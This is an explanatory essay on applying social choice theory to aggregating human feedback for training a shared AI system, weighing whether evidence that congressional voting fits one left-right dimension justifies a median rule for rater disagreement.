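# Why legislative one-dimensionality may not transfer to disputes over AI behavior

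## One-dimensional disagreement and why it matters for a shared AI

Political scientists can predict most recorded votes in the United States Congress from one number per member, the member's position on a left-right line. A company that offers one AI system to millions of people also faces a collective choice, because it must pick how the system behaves even though users disagree. If that disagreement ran along one line too, the company could adopt the middle position, which long-standing theory shows would be stable and hard to manipulate. It remains disputed whether the line in Congress reflects how people disagree in general or how Congress works.

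Developers already make this collective choice, mostly without describing it as one. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model trained on many such picks gives every response a single score, and the developer trains the AI to produce high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when raters disagree because their values differ, fitting one score to all of them amounts to adding up votes. They add that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to score each response independently, the standard method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

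The Borda count is easy to game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters and four candidates, in which a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. One voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly moves B to last place, B falls to 9 points and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had designed the scheme for honest people.

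Raters can manipulate an AI's training in much the same way, by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two raters, each of whom cares about a different feature of responses. Response *a* has half a unit of each feature. Response *b* has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest reports favor *a*, whose total benefit is 1 against 0.75 for *b*. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, the reported total for *a* drops to 0.5, *b* wins, and the first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper also proves that, under one published training method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

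These theorems show what raters could do, but not how often they do it. A contractor comparing two recipes for lentil soup has little reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes the danger to annotators who understand the aggregation rule and want to steer the model. Such annotators seem more likely on politically charged prompts, or where the model's behavior will affect the raters themselves.

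### A voting cycle among three raters

Misreporting is one difficulty, but another arises even when everyone is honest. Suppose a user asks an AI whether two prescription drugs are safe to take together, and three raters judge three styles of response.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain answer | Answer with warnings | Refusal |
| 2 | Answer with warnings | Refusal | Plain answer |
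| 3 | Refusal | Plain answer | Answer with warnings |

Rater 3 thinks the AI should either leave the question to a pharmacist or answer it properly, and ranks the answer with warnings last. In pairwise comparisons, Raters 1 and 3 prefer the plain answer to the answer with warnings, Raters 1 and 2 prefer the answer with warnings to a refusal, and Raters 2 and 3 prefer a refusal to the plain answer. Each style loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority preference is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

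When preferences form a cycle, whoever orders the comparisons can change the winner even if the raters' opinions stay the same. If raters first compare the plain answer to the answer with warnings, the plain answer wins and then loses to the refusal. If they first compare the answer with warnings to the refusal, the answer with warnings wins and then loses to the plain answer.

The cycle disappears if the raters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each person has one favorite and likes options less the farther they lie from it on either side. The natural line here runs from refusal through answer with warnings to plain answer. Raters 1 and 2 fit it, but rater 3 likes both ends better than the middle. Suppose rater 3 instead ranked refusal first, the answer with warnings second and the plain answer last. Then the answer with warnings would beat each of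 the others by two votes to one, and there would be no cycle. Reordering the styles would not make the original preferences single-peaked, because a person with single-peaked preferences over three options never ranks the middle one last, and in the table each style is ranked last by one of the raters.

The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked on a common line, majority comparisons always produce a consistent ranking. The top option is the favorite of the median voter, the one with as many voters' favorites to the left as to the right. The condition requires voters to agree only on the order of the options along the line. They can still disagree completely about which option is best, and someone in the middle can prefer a distant option on the left to a nearer one on the right.

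### Why lying to a median rule gains nothing

The median also gives raters no reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters each name the level of caution they would like from an AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their favorites are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The median is 5. The rater at 8 wants more caution than that, but reporting 10 would leave the median at 5. Only a report below 5 would move it, and it would then move down, away from what this rater wants. The rater at 2 likewise can't lower the median by exaggerating, and the rater at 5 already has the ideal outcome. If the average were used instead, the rater at 8 would gain by reporting 10, because that would raise the result from 5.4 to 5.8.

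Economists call a rule strategyproof when no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with first showing that the median rule is strategyproof and selects the majority's choice. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, then worked out which other rules are strategyproof. Among rules that ask people only for their favorite, treat them all alike and never pick an outcome that everyone would trade for another, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that take the median after adding some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of voters. In the example, a developer who wanted to lean toward caution could add two permanent ballots at 10. The median of the seven numbers is 8, and still nobody can gain by lying. A developer therefore has some freedom to tilt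 the outcome, provided the tilt does not depend on what the raters report.

All of this depends on restricting the preferences people may have. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a companion result published in 1975, proved that without such a restriction, any voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and has more than two possible outcomes either gives someone, in some situation, a reason to lie or lets one fixed voter decide. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to AI training. They show that with *k* raters and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the greatest possible benefit to the group. A lottery partly avoids the problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses as its main example a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's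 wishes, but few developers would want to explain that rule to their users. Restricting preferences to a single line is appealing because it removes the need for either a fixed decision-maker or a lottery.

### How Congress comes to look like a line

The best-known evidence that real disagreement can fit on a line comes from roll calls, which record how each legislator voted. Researchers interpret them with the spatial model of voting, in which each legislator has an ideal point, the outcome he or she likes best, and likes other outcomes less the farther they are from it. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman's *NOMINATE and American Political History* gives the example of a moderate hawk who wants to spend $300 billion on defense. That legislator would like $250 billion less and $200 billion less still, and would find $400 billion foolish and $500 billion more so. The choice between $299 billion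 and $301 billion would be close to a coin toss.

Researchers can't observe ideal points directly, so they estimate them by scaling, a statistical method that places people on one or more lines so that their positions predict their recorded choices. Everson and colleagues illustrate this with three legislators and two votes. A votes yes both times, B votes yes and then no, and C votes no both times. If the legislators stand in the order A, B, C, a single cut between B and C separates yes from no on the first vote, and a single cut between A and B does so on the second. In the order A, C, B, no single cut works for the first vote, because C, the only opponent, stands between the two supporters. Researchers can therefore infer from the votes alone that B belongs in the middle, but not which end is the left.

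Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, did this for both chambers from 1789 to 1985 with a method called NOMINATE, short for Nominal Three-Step Estimation. They represented each roll call by two points, one for the outcome if the measure passes and one for the outcome if it fails. On a line, the midpoint between the two is the cutting point, and legislators on either side of it should vote differently. Because legislators sometimes do not, the method works with probabilities:

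P(yes) = exp(u_yes) / [exp(u_yes) + exp(u_no)], where u = β · exp(−d²/8)

Here *d* is the distance from the legislator's ideal point to the outcome, and β measures how much distance matters compared with everything the model leaves out. A legislator at the cutting point votes yes with probability one half, and the probability moves toward zero or one the farther the legislator is from that point. A computer then searches for the positions of legislators and roll calls that make the actual votes most probable. The calculation does not use party membership.

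The data covered 70,234 roll calls and more than ten million individual choices. One dimension accounted for about 80 percent of those choices, and a second added about 3 percentage points. Further dimensions added almost nothing. In the Senate, a third improved the figure by one point but required 77,479 extra parameters. Poole and Rosenthal therefore described Congress as having one and a half dimensions. In the postwar period, the first dimension was the division over economic policy, and the half dimension had most to do with civil rights, which split northern from southern Democrats. By 1981–82 the House was close to one-dimensional, and a single dimension correctly classified 84 percent of its votes.

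Percentages like these need a baseline, because many votes are lopsided and anyone who always guesses the majority side will do fairly well. The usual correction is the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE:

APRE = (minority-side votes − model's errors) / minority-side votes, with each quantity summed over all roll calls

Suppose 100 senators split 60 to 40. Guessing that every senator votes with the majority produces 40 errors. If a line misplaces only 10 senators, it avoids 30 of those 40 errors and scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the line does no better than guessing, and 1 means it makes no mistakes. Across 99 Houses, the first of Poole and Rosenthal's dimensions classified an average of 84.3 percent of votes correctly, while guessing the majority would have been right 66.7 percent of the time. Those averages imply an aggregate score (APRE) of about 0.53. The second dimension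 by itself classified 70.8 percent correctly, which implies an APRE of only about 0.12. The first dimension clearly dominates, but it removes only a little over half of the errors made by guessing, so the 84 percent figure makes it seem closer to a complete account than it is. Simulated legislatures with many underlying issues can also produce a good one-dimensional fit.

### From roll calls to raters

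The inference that would carry this finding over to AI has four steps.

1. A single line predicts most roll-call votes in Congress.
2. Legislators' preferences therefore lie on a single line, with one peak each.
3. Disagreement among people in general has this form, so disagreement among raters about AI behavior has it too.
4. A developer can therefore ask raters for their favorite positions, adopt the median, and expect a stable result that no rater can improve by lying.

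If raters' preferences were single-peaked on one line, the theorems of Black and Moulin would justify choosing the median position. The weak steps in the argument are inferring preferences from votes and generalizing from legislators to everyone else. Critics of this inference point to three institutions that help make voting in Congress one-dimensional and that a person rating AI responses one at a time does not face.

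Party discipline is one reason legislative votes can fit on a single line. Party leaders use pressure or rewards to make members vote together, whatever their own views. If every member always voted with the party, a line with one party at each end would predict every party-line vote perfectly, but it wouldn't show what any member wanted.

Agenda control, the power to decide which questions come to a vote and which alternatives are offered, can have a similar effect without pressure on individuals. Leaders can block votes on questions that would split their own side. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones on which the parties already differ, so the voting record contains little evidence of other disagreements.

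The last is bundling, which combines positions on separate issues into one package that members must accept or reject as a whole. A member who likes a bill's farm provisions but dislikes its tax provisions can cast only one vote, so the voting record doesn't show the member's separate opinions.

Poole and Rosenthal's own work is consistent with this suspicion. They observe that loyalty to a party and loyalty to an ideology both lead to consistent, stable voting, and that the main dimension can be read as running from strong loyalty to one party, through weak loyalty to either, to strong loyalty to the other. Their model fits worst in 1815–25, after the Federalist party collapsed, and in the early 1850s, when the Whigs did. We would expect this if parties keep voting one-dimensional. But in the 1850s the conflict over slavery was breaking up both the Whigs and the voting pattern, so we can't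 tell from that period whether the party's collapse or the conflict itself caused the poor fit. Everson and colleagues admire the method but think that politics itself, or some process within it, probably produces the single dimension.

The evidence on agendas is more mixed. Poole and Rosenthal checked whether Congresses that dealt with a wider range of topics needed more dimensions, and found no meaningful relationship. This counts against the simplest version of the agenda argument, in which Congress looks one-dimensional because it discusses only a few topics. It does not test the version in which leaders choose, within each topic, the questions their party agrees on. The test was also weak because the range of topics varied so little over the last century of the data.

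Raters are also subject to some agenda control. Someone, usually with the help of a language model, produces the candidate responses, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores a reward model learns can shift when the set contains many near-copies of the same answer. Unlike in Congress, though, no party leader selects the responses to keep a coalition together.

The reply to the critics is that ideology produces the single dimension, and that legislators would vote in much the same pattern without pressure from party leaders. In Poole and Rosenthal's example, a contemporary liberal is likely to favor a higher minimum wage, affirmative action and federal funding of health care, and the first position predicts the others fairly well. If ordinary people combine their opinions in the same way, raters' judgments of AI behavior will fall along the same dimension. Surveys have measured how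 far the public does combine opinions this way, and the results depend a good deal on who is surveyed and how.

### Low dimensionality, high constraint and single-peakedness

Arguments about this inference often treat three different claims as one, although any of them can be true of a group without the others. Dimensionality is the number of separate underlying positions we must assign each person to explain the shared pattern in a group's choices. Constraint, a term Poole and Rosenthal take from the political scientist Philip Converse, is how well a person's choices on some questions predict that person's choices on others. Single-peakedness describes the shape of each person's preferences along a line, once such a line exists.

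Voting in the House of 1977–78 showed both low dimensionality and high constraint. Poole and Rosenthal sorted the 1,540 roll calls into four subject areas, scaled each separately, and correlated the distances between members across areas. The correlations were around 0.9 among three of the areas and between 0.7 and 0.8 for pairs that included the fourth, foreign and defense policy. Someone who knew members' positions on welfare could have predicted their positions on government management quite well.

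Constraint can be low even without extra dimensions. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, neither the first dimension nor the second explained votes on agriculture well. Raters' choices could be similarly hard to predict. Suppose their only shared pattern is a weak tendency to favor or oppose warnings, and they otherwise follow personal taste. One dimension would then capture everything they have in common but predict few of their choices, and the median position on it would be a poor guide to what most of them want. Votes can also be predictable when more than one dimension matters. Two dimensions mattered in the House of 1957–58 because southern Democrats could be liberal on economic questions and conservative on race, but anyone who knew both of a member's positions could predict that member's votes fairly well.

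Single-peakedness is the claim the median rule relies on, and the one for which roll calls offer the least evidence. NOMINATE does not test it, because the formula above assumes that each legislator has a single peak. When the two extremes vote together against a compromise, the method can only count some of those votes as errors. A good fit does suggest that such votes are uncommon in Congress, but it can't show that raters never resemble rater 3 in the table, who wanted a refusal or a plain answer and nothing in between.

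Single-peaked preferences are sufficient, but not necessary, for a median rule to resist lying. *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti, 2007) shows that single-crossing preferences also suffice. Roughly, this means that one can line people up so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers the first stands on one side of everyone who prefers the second. A cutting point on a roll call describes this pattern, but the condition must hold for every pair of options, including pairs that were never put to a vote.

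### What survives when there are several dimensions

If the critics are right and raters disagree along several dimensions, the median rule keeps only one of its two virtues, because its result is no longer stable against majority challenge. Suppose three raters care about the length and the caution of a response, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and their favorite combinations are (1, 9), (5, 2) and (8, 6). A developer who takes the median on each issue gets (5, 6), which is nobody's favorite. If each rater prefers the nearer of two points, the second and third raters would both vote for (6, 5) over (5, 6). Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result does not extend beyond one dimension. They offer a weaker substitute in which, under certain conditions, the average voter's favorite is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64 percent of the vote.

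Some voting rules remain strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by lying, even when there are several dimensions. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, a working paper published as an article in 1983, studied choices among points in a space of any number of dimensions. They proved that any strategyproof rule that chooses a point whenever it is everyone's favorite breaks up into separate one-dimensional rules, one for each issue, each using only what people report about that issue. Issue-by-issue medians belong to this family. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, similarly showed that, for a multidimensional version of single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule that can reach all the outcomes is a generalized median scheme.

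Border and Jordan's theorem requires preferences to be separable across issues as well as single-peaked on each. Preferences are separable if a person's ranking of positions on one issue never depends on the outcomes on the others. For example, a rater with separable preferences who prefers long responses to short ones does so whether the responses are cautious or blunt.

Raters may not satisfy this condition, and those who don't can sometimes gain by lying. Imagine a rater whose favorite response is long and frank, at length 8 and caution 2, but who finds long responses tedious when they are full of warnings. For every two points of caution above 2, this rater's preferred length drops by one. The other two raters report caution levels of 6 and 9 and lengths of 4 and 9. The median caution will be 6 unless the first rater reports more than 6, and at caution 6 the first rater would like a length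 of 6. An honest report of 8 makes the median length 8, while a false report of 6 makes it 6, which the rater prefers. Border and Jordan show that once even small interactions of this kind between issues are allowed, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

The requirement is slightly weaker than full separability. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) prove in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* that generalized medians remain strategyproof if moving closer to a person's favorite position on one issue, without overshooting it, makes that person better off whatever the positions on the other issues. The level of caution may then affect how much a rater cares about length, as long as it doesn't change whether the rater prefers longer or shorter responses. The preferences of the rater in the example don't meet even this weaker requirement.

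They also deal with cases where some combinations of positions may be impossible. Suppose a response has room for ten lines, to divide among examples, warnings and sources. One rater wants five lines of examples and five of warnings, another wants five of examples and five of sources, and a third wants five of warnings and five of sources. The median for each is five, which makes fifteen lines when only ten fit. Strategyproof rules still exist, but they have to coordinate the choices on different issues, and for some sets of feasible outcomes this gives certain participants a great deal of power.

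Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for AI training that relies on the same conditions. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of a response and takes the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. They prove that a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, provided the data cover the possible behaviors well enough. The proof assumes that a rater's overall judgment is a weighted sum of the features, which rules out interactions like the one between length and warnings. It also assumes that each feature has a fixed range and that the AI can produce every combination of levels within those ranges.

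An issue-by-issue median depends on which axes are treated as the issues. For the three raters at (1, 9), (5, 2) and (8, 6), the median on length and caution is (5, 6). If the developer rotates the axes by 45 degrees, measuring the sum of length and caution and the difference between them, the median becomes (6, 4) in the original coordinates. Scaling does not settle which axes to use. Poole and Rosenthal note that their two dimensions for Congress fit the data equally well as an economic and a regional division or, after a rotation, as a division between liberals and conservatives and another between parties. A developer who found two dimensions in a preference dataset would still have to learn from the raters which questions they judge independently of one another.

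## Simulations and theory: how many issues can look like one

Legislators who disagree about many separate issues can still produce a voting record that fits well on one line. Agenda control, party discipline and bundling can each cause this. It can also happen without any of these institutions, simply because people fall into two camps, which complicates both sides of the argument about AI raters.

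### Six legislators and five votes

Suppose party A has members A1, A2 and A3, party B has members B1, B2 and B3, and they vote five times.

| Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3 |
| 2 | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3 |
| 3 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2, B3 |
| 4 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B1, B3 |
| 5 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1, B2 |

With the legislators in the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, a cut in the middle reproduces both party-line votes. On vote 3 the best cut falls just after A1 and misplaces B1, and on vote 5 it falls just before B3 and misplaces A3. On vote 4 no cut does better than predicting that everyone votes no, which misplaces A2 and B2. That makes 4 errors, and no other ordering makes fewer. The minority sides cast 12 votes in all, so APRE, the share of minority-side votes that the line accounts for, is (12 − 4)/12 = 0.67. A spatial model would need three dimensions to reproduce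 all five votes exactly.

Now suppose the leaders of both parties dislike votes that split their members, and remove votes 3, 4 and 5 from the agenda. Six minority votes remain, and the line classifies all of them correctly, so APRE is 1 even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Party discipline can do the same. If A's leaders make their members vote yes on everything and B's leaders make theirs vote no, all five votes split three to three and APRE is again 1. Bundling can also have this effect. Suppose votes 3, 4 and 5 each concern a bridge that two legislators want and the other four would rather not pay for. If each legislator values a bridge at home more than the cost of the other two, a single bill for all three bridges passes six to nothing. Scaling methods discard unanimous votes because they don't help distinguish legislators' positions, so only the party-line votes are left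 to analyze.

A researcher couldn't tell from the roll calls alone whether they came from any of these legislatures or from one whose six members really disagree about a single thing. Raters who judged the five questions one at a time, with no leader to please, would produce the record on which a line scores 0.67. Even that is higher than the roughly 0.53 that a line scores across 99 real Houses, but six people are far easier to put in order than 435, so the 0.67 means little by itself.

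### Committees that hold bills back

In Congress, much of the agenda control happens in committees, which can keep bills in their area from reaching the floor. Snyder (1992), in *Committee Power, Structure-Induced Equilibria, and Roll Call Voting*, studied how this gatekeeping affects the voting record. Talbert and Potoski (2002), in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, quote Snyder's main estimate that when the underlying disagreement has two to four dimensions, a well-chosen line still classifies 78 to 87 percent of floor votes correctly. Studies of actual votes in Congress report fits in about the same range.

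Rosenthal (1991), in *The Unidimensional Congress Is Not the Result of Selective Gatekeeping*, rejected this explanation, and Snyder replied with the note *Gatekeeping or Not, Sample Selection in the Roll Call Agenda Matters*. Both titles could be true, because the votes that reach the floor might be an unrepresentative sample of what members disagree about even if committees don't cause the single dimension. Party leaders, for instance, also filter what reaches the floor. *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress* compares measures of party control with measures of one-dimensionality in the House from 1875 to 1997. It argues that leaders can make a multidimensional House look more one-dimensional by working through the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate.

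Members cosponsor bills before the agenda filter operates, so comparing cosponsorship with floor votes can show what the filter removes. Talbert and Potoski scaled the bills that House members cosponsored in 1993–96 in the same way as their floor votes. They counted four dimensions of cosponsorship in the first of the two Congresses and three in the second, against one dimension on the floor. The gap is probably a little smaller, because a second floor dimension also met their threshold of a gain of at least 2 percentage points in APRE. The main cosponsorship dimension was still the division between the parties, so the filter can't be the only source of that division. The filter seems to remove the other dimensions, including a division over farm supports and environmental protection that cut across both parties.

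### Voting as a team

In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), which reviews what Senate roll calls were about, the political scientist Frances Lee attributes much of the left-right line to party discipline, or "teamsmanship". *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) summarizes her as finding that many votes with no apparent ideological content, such as those on how to distribute public money, still divided the parties and so fell neatly on the line. Any issue on which the parties take opposite sides will land on the main dimension, in Lee's words, "whether or not it has any ideological content".

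Teamsmanship would also explain why issues such as civil rights and abortion, which once lay off the main dimension, now lie on it. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that these two issues may have moved because the parties took opposing positions on them, without any change in how legislators or the public relate them to economic policy. They add that roll calls can't distinguish this explanation from the view that ideology produces the single dimension.

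Some of Poole and Rosenthal's historical results bear on the choice, but they are mixed. Their one-dimensional model fitted the House unusually well around 1900, when party leadership was strong. Outside that period, from 1853 on, the typical probability that the model gave to a member's actual vote (a geometric mean) stayed between 0.64 and 0.74, where a coin toss would give 0.5. The better fit around 1900 favors discipline as the explanation, but the parties were also farther apart then than in the 1980s, so strong leadership may not be the cause.

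On the other side, individual members have hardly moved along the line since the Second World War. Voting patterns changed mainly when new members replaced old ones. If leaders were pushing members back and forth, we would expect more movement within careers. The stability suggests that elections sort people into positions they then keep, but it doesn't rule out party influence. Poole and Rosenthal mention that in the 1970s, House Democrats who strayed too far from the northern wing lost the committee privileges their seniority would have given them. A party that can choose or discourage candidates also doesn't need to move members once they are elected.

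### Why candidates offer bundles

Bundling also needs an explanation, because there is no obvious reason a candidate's position on taxes should be tied to their position on immigration. *Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray 2019) offers an explanation that does not involve party leaders. In its model, all voters want the pair of policies that would be best for society, but they have different information about which pair that is. Two candidates each propose a pair, and the voters' loss is the squared distance between the winner's proposal and the best pair.

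The right answers on two issues may be logically connected. In McMurray's example of a recession, government spending and monetary stimulus will probably either both work or both fail, depending on which theory of the economy is correct, so evidence for one is also evidence for the other.

If two issues have no such connection, the candidates can settle at opposite ends of any line through the space of policies, and any bundle can last. Even a slight connection leaves only two possible bundlings in equilibrium. One joins the positions that tend to be right together and the other joins positions that don't, but the second is unstable. The model therefore predicts that candidates will choose the first, just as they would if the connection were perfect.

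The voters need not share this consistency, and McMurray's formulas show how large the difference can be. Suppose the best policies on two issues correlate at only 0.05, and a voter has received signals *s*₁ and *s*₂ about them. The voter's estimates of the best policies are proportional to:

issue 1: *s*₁ + 0.05 *s*₂

issue 2: 0.05 *s*₁ + *s*₂

The signals are unrelated on average, so across voters the two estimates correlate at about 0.10. A voter's opinion on one issue would account for about 1 percent of the variation in opinion on the other. But the candidates' positions on the two issues would match perfectly, and a legislature full of such candidates would be one-dimensional.

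This model is stylized, with two candidates and a good deal of symmetry, and many readers will find it generous to assume that voters disagree only about facts. McMurray argues that a mixture of shared and private interests gives similar results. The model only partly supports the critics, since it attributes the bundles to logical connections between issues, which raters could perceive too. But it shows that a perfectly one-dimensional set of politicians can represent a public with almost no constraint. Raters who judge single responses record their opinions directly rather than through a candidate. They would face bundled choices, as voters do, if a developer asked them to choose between two complete assistants, each with its own habits on privacy, medical advice and humor.

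### How well should a line fit by accident?

Under each of these explanations, a line could fit Congress well even if disagreement there weren't one-dimensional. To judge the actual fit, we need to know how well a line would fit if disagreement had several dimensions. APRE doesn't measure this, because it compares the line with a guess that everyone joins the majority, and a line beats that guess even in a space with two equally important dimensions.

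If legislators are spread evenly over a disk and a vote splits them in half along a diameter, a left-right ordering classifies all of them correctly when the vote separates left from right, but only half when it separates top from bottom. Averaged over all the directions a vote might take, the ordering classifies three quarters of the legislators correctly.

Koford (1989), in *Dimensions in Congressional Voting*, applied baselines of this kind to several published studies. Koford estimated that one dimension correctly classifies 66 to 75 percent of votes even when they are not one-dimensional, and that after rescaling to allow for this, it succeeds on only 25 to 50 percent. For example, Poole and Rosenthal's overall figure is about 80 percent. One dimension therefore achieves 14 of the 34 percentage points above a 66 percent baseline, or 41 percent, and 5 of the 25 points above a 75 percent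 baseline, or 20 percent.

Poole and Rosenthal accepted that the question was fair and calculated their own baseline. They assumed legislators were spread evenly through a sphere with a given number of dimensions and voted without error on randomly placed roll calls whose margins matched the historical record. The table shows how well one dimension would classify House votes under these assumptions. The APRE values follow from the classification rates and the 65.9 percent of votes that guessing the majority would classify correctly.

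| True number of dimensions | Correctly classified by one dimension | Implied APRE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 78.9% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 74.8% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 71.2% | 0.16 |
| 9 | 69.2% | 0.10 |

The two-dimensional row can't be compared directly with the 80 percent observed in Congress, because real legislators make errors, in the sense that even a two-dimensional model misclassifies 16.5 percent of their votes. A line would correctly classify 78.9 percent of the other votes and, by luck, 21.1 percent of the errors. The proper benchmark is therefore 0.835 × 78.9 + 0.165 × 21.1, or 69.4 percent, which is more than ten points below the observed figure.

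This seems convincing against the view that Congress has two equally important dimensions with members spread evenly over them, but it doesn't rule out one large dimension and several small ones. The dispute continued in *On Dimensionalizing Roll Call Votes in the U.S. Congress* (Poole, Rosenthal and Koford, 1991), where Koford still maintained that much roll-call voting "does not fit a single dimension".

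Koford (1994) later also argued, in *What Can We Learn About Congressional Politics from Dimensional Studies*, that NOMINATE goes wrong when legislators care more about some issues than others. Votes on redistribution fit the model, but on local projects and regulation, members can trade votes on issues they care little about for votes on issues they care more about, as the six legislators did with their bridges. The resulting coalitions don't reflect anyone's position on a line. Raters who work separately can't trade votes, so their judgments should not have this distortion.

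James Heckman and James Snyder (1997) concluded that voting in Congress has considerably more than one or two dimensions. They assumed that the probability of a yes vote changes linearly with a legislator's position on each dimension, whereas NOMINATE uses a curve. Yet Talbert and Potoski report that the two methods place legislators almost identically, with correlations generally above 0.9. The disagreement is mostly about how much improvement in fit should count as evidence of another dimension.

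No standard test settles how many dimensions to keep. Poole and Rosenthal examined three Houses closely, adding dimensions well past the point of usefulness, and judged nearly everything after the second to be noise. The exception was the House of 1851–52, where they saw evidence of up to four dimensions, though all four together accounted for only 78 percent of choices. A skeptic can reply that a dimension may matter a great deal on a few votes and barely change the average. Aldrich and colleagues call the choice a judgment and point out that a researcher can always reproduce every vote by adding enough dimensions.

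Ignoring a dimension that adds half a percentage point does no harm if the aim is to predict votes, but a median rule requires a stricter standard. Aldrich and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Gerald Kramer that even an infinitesimal departure from a single dimension can leave no median position that beats every alternative. So a developer can't justify the claim of stability by showing that a line predicts most of the raters' choices, however high the share.

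### Two camps are enough

Another weakness of Poole and Rosenthal's benchmark is that it spreads legislators evenly through the sphere, with no parties. Aldrich and colleagues asked what happens when legislators form two clusters instead.

They simulated a legislature of 101 members, with 51 in one party and 50 in the other. Members could disagree on any number of separate issues from 1 to 10, or on 15 or 20, and each issue was a true dimension. Within each party, a member's positions on different issues were independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The parties' centers were a distance *D* apart on one to four of the issues, with *D* ranging from 0 to 7, and coincided on the rest. For each vote, they picked a status quo and a proposal at random from a large sphere around the members. Each member was more likely to vote for the closer option the more the two differed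 in squared distance from that member. They generated 5,000 such votes, kept 525 on which more than 3 percent of members were in the minority, and scaled them with a version of NOMINATE. They did this 3,600 times, once for each combination of settings.

The simulation has no whips, committees or party leaders. Party members vote only on their own preferences, and the agenda is random.

When the parties did not differ, scaling worked as it should. One-dimensional APRE fell quickly as dimensions were added, and it reached the levels of the real Senate of 1945–2010 only when the true number of dimensions was between one and three. When the parties moved apart, one-dimensional APRE stopped depending on the true number. From a separation of about 3, it typically lay within the range of real Senates whether members disagreed along one, four, seven or fifteen dimensions. The gains from fitting a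 second, third or fourth dimension also shrank toward zero as the parties moved apart.

A short calculation shows why. If the party centers lie 3 apart on each of four issues, the distance between them is √(4 × 3²) = 6, so each is 3 from the midpoint. Members' positions have a variance of 1 within each party, so their total variance along the line joining the centers is 1 + 3² = 10. In every other direction it is still 1. Even with fifteen dimensions, the variance along one is ten times that along any other, and a randomly chosen proposal will nearly always differ from the status quo at least somewhat in that direction. If the parties are 3 apart on only one issue, the variance along the party line is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, only 3.25 times that in any other direction. Aldrich and colleagues note that the runs in which one dimension fitted conspicuously worse than usual were those where the parties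 differed on a single issue.

They consider a separation of 3 modest because the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since World War II, appears to have had a separation of 3 or 4. But they measure that separation with NOMINATE scores, and if party discipline pushes those scores apart, the senators' own preferences may be closer together than their scores.

One can also debate whether the line in these simulations should be called an artifact. Two parties that differ on four issues do give those issues a shared structure, so a member's position on one is a fair guide to their positions on the other three. The scaling captures that structure correctly, but it doesn't show that nothing else divides the members. They also disagree about up to sixteen other issues on which party doesn't predict their positions.

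### Looking inside each party

The simulations also suggested scaling each party separately as a remedy. When Aldrich and colleagues did this, the distance between the simulated parties had almost no effect, and the results again reflected the true number of dimensions fairly well. In a few highly polarized cases, the results showed one dimension too few.

They then did the same with the actual Senate from 1945 to 2010. The Senate as a whole became steadily more one-dimensional, until in recent years a second dimension added nothing. But when they scaled each party separately, they found no such trend, and if anything slightly more dimensions toward the end. They also compared the record since 1960 with simulations that had one and five dimensions. It looked more like a five-dimensional body whose parties were drifting apart than one whose disagreements were being reduced to a single dimension,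 though they note that this comparison is not a formal test.

Scaling one party at a time means dropping the votes on which that party was united. Dropping those votes could have produced the result by itself, but scaling the whole Senate using only the remaining votes barely changed the findings.

The remaining votes raise a harder objection. The method assumes that votes dividing a party reach the floor at random, but leaders may allow them only in particular circumstances. And if members followed their party on everything and otherwise voted by whim, removing the effect of party would leave pure noise, which also looks high-dimensional. Aldrich and colleagues think members are unlikely to vote this way, because senators hold consistent positions over time, even relative to others in their own party. That consistency shows that real differences exist within parties, but it is less certain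 how many dimensions those differences have.

### Polarized raters

The simulated legislators resemble AI raters more than they resemble members of Congress, since they answer each question separately and are accountable to no one else. Critics of the legislative analogy therefore can't rule out a single dimension among raters just because nobody disciplines them. If a developer recruits half the raters from each of two political camps, and the camps differ on several features of responses, scaling the ratings may well produce a single dimension.

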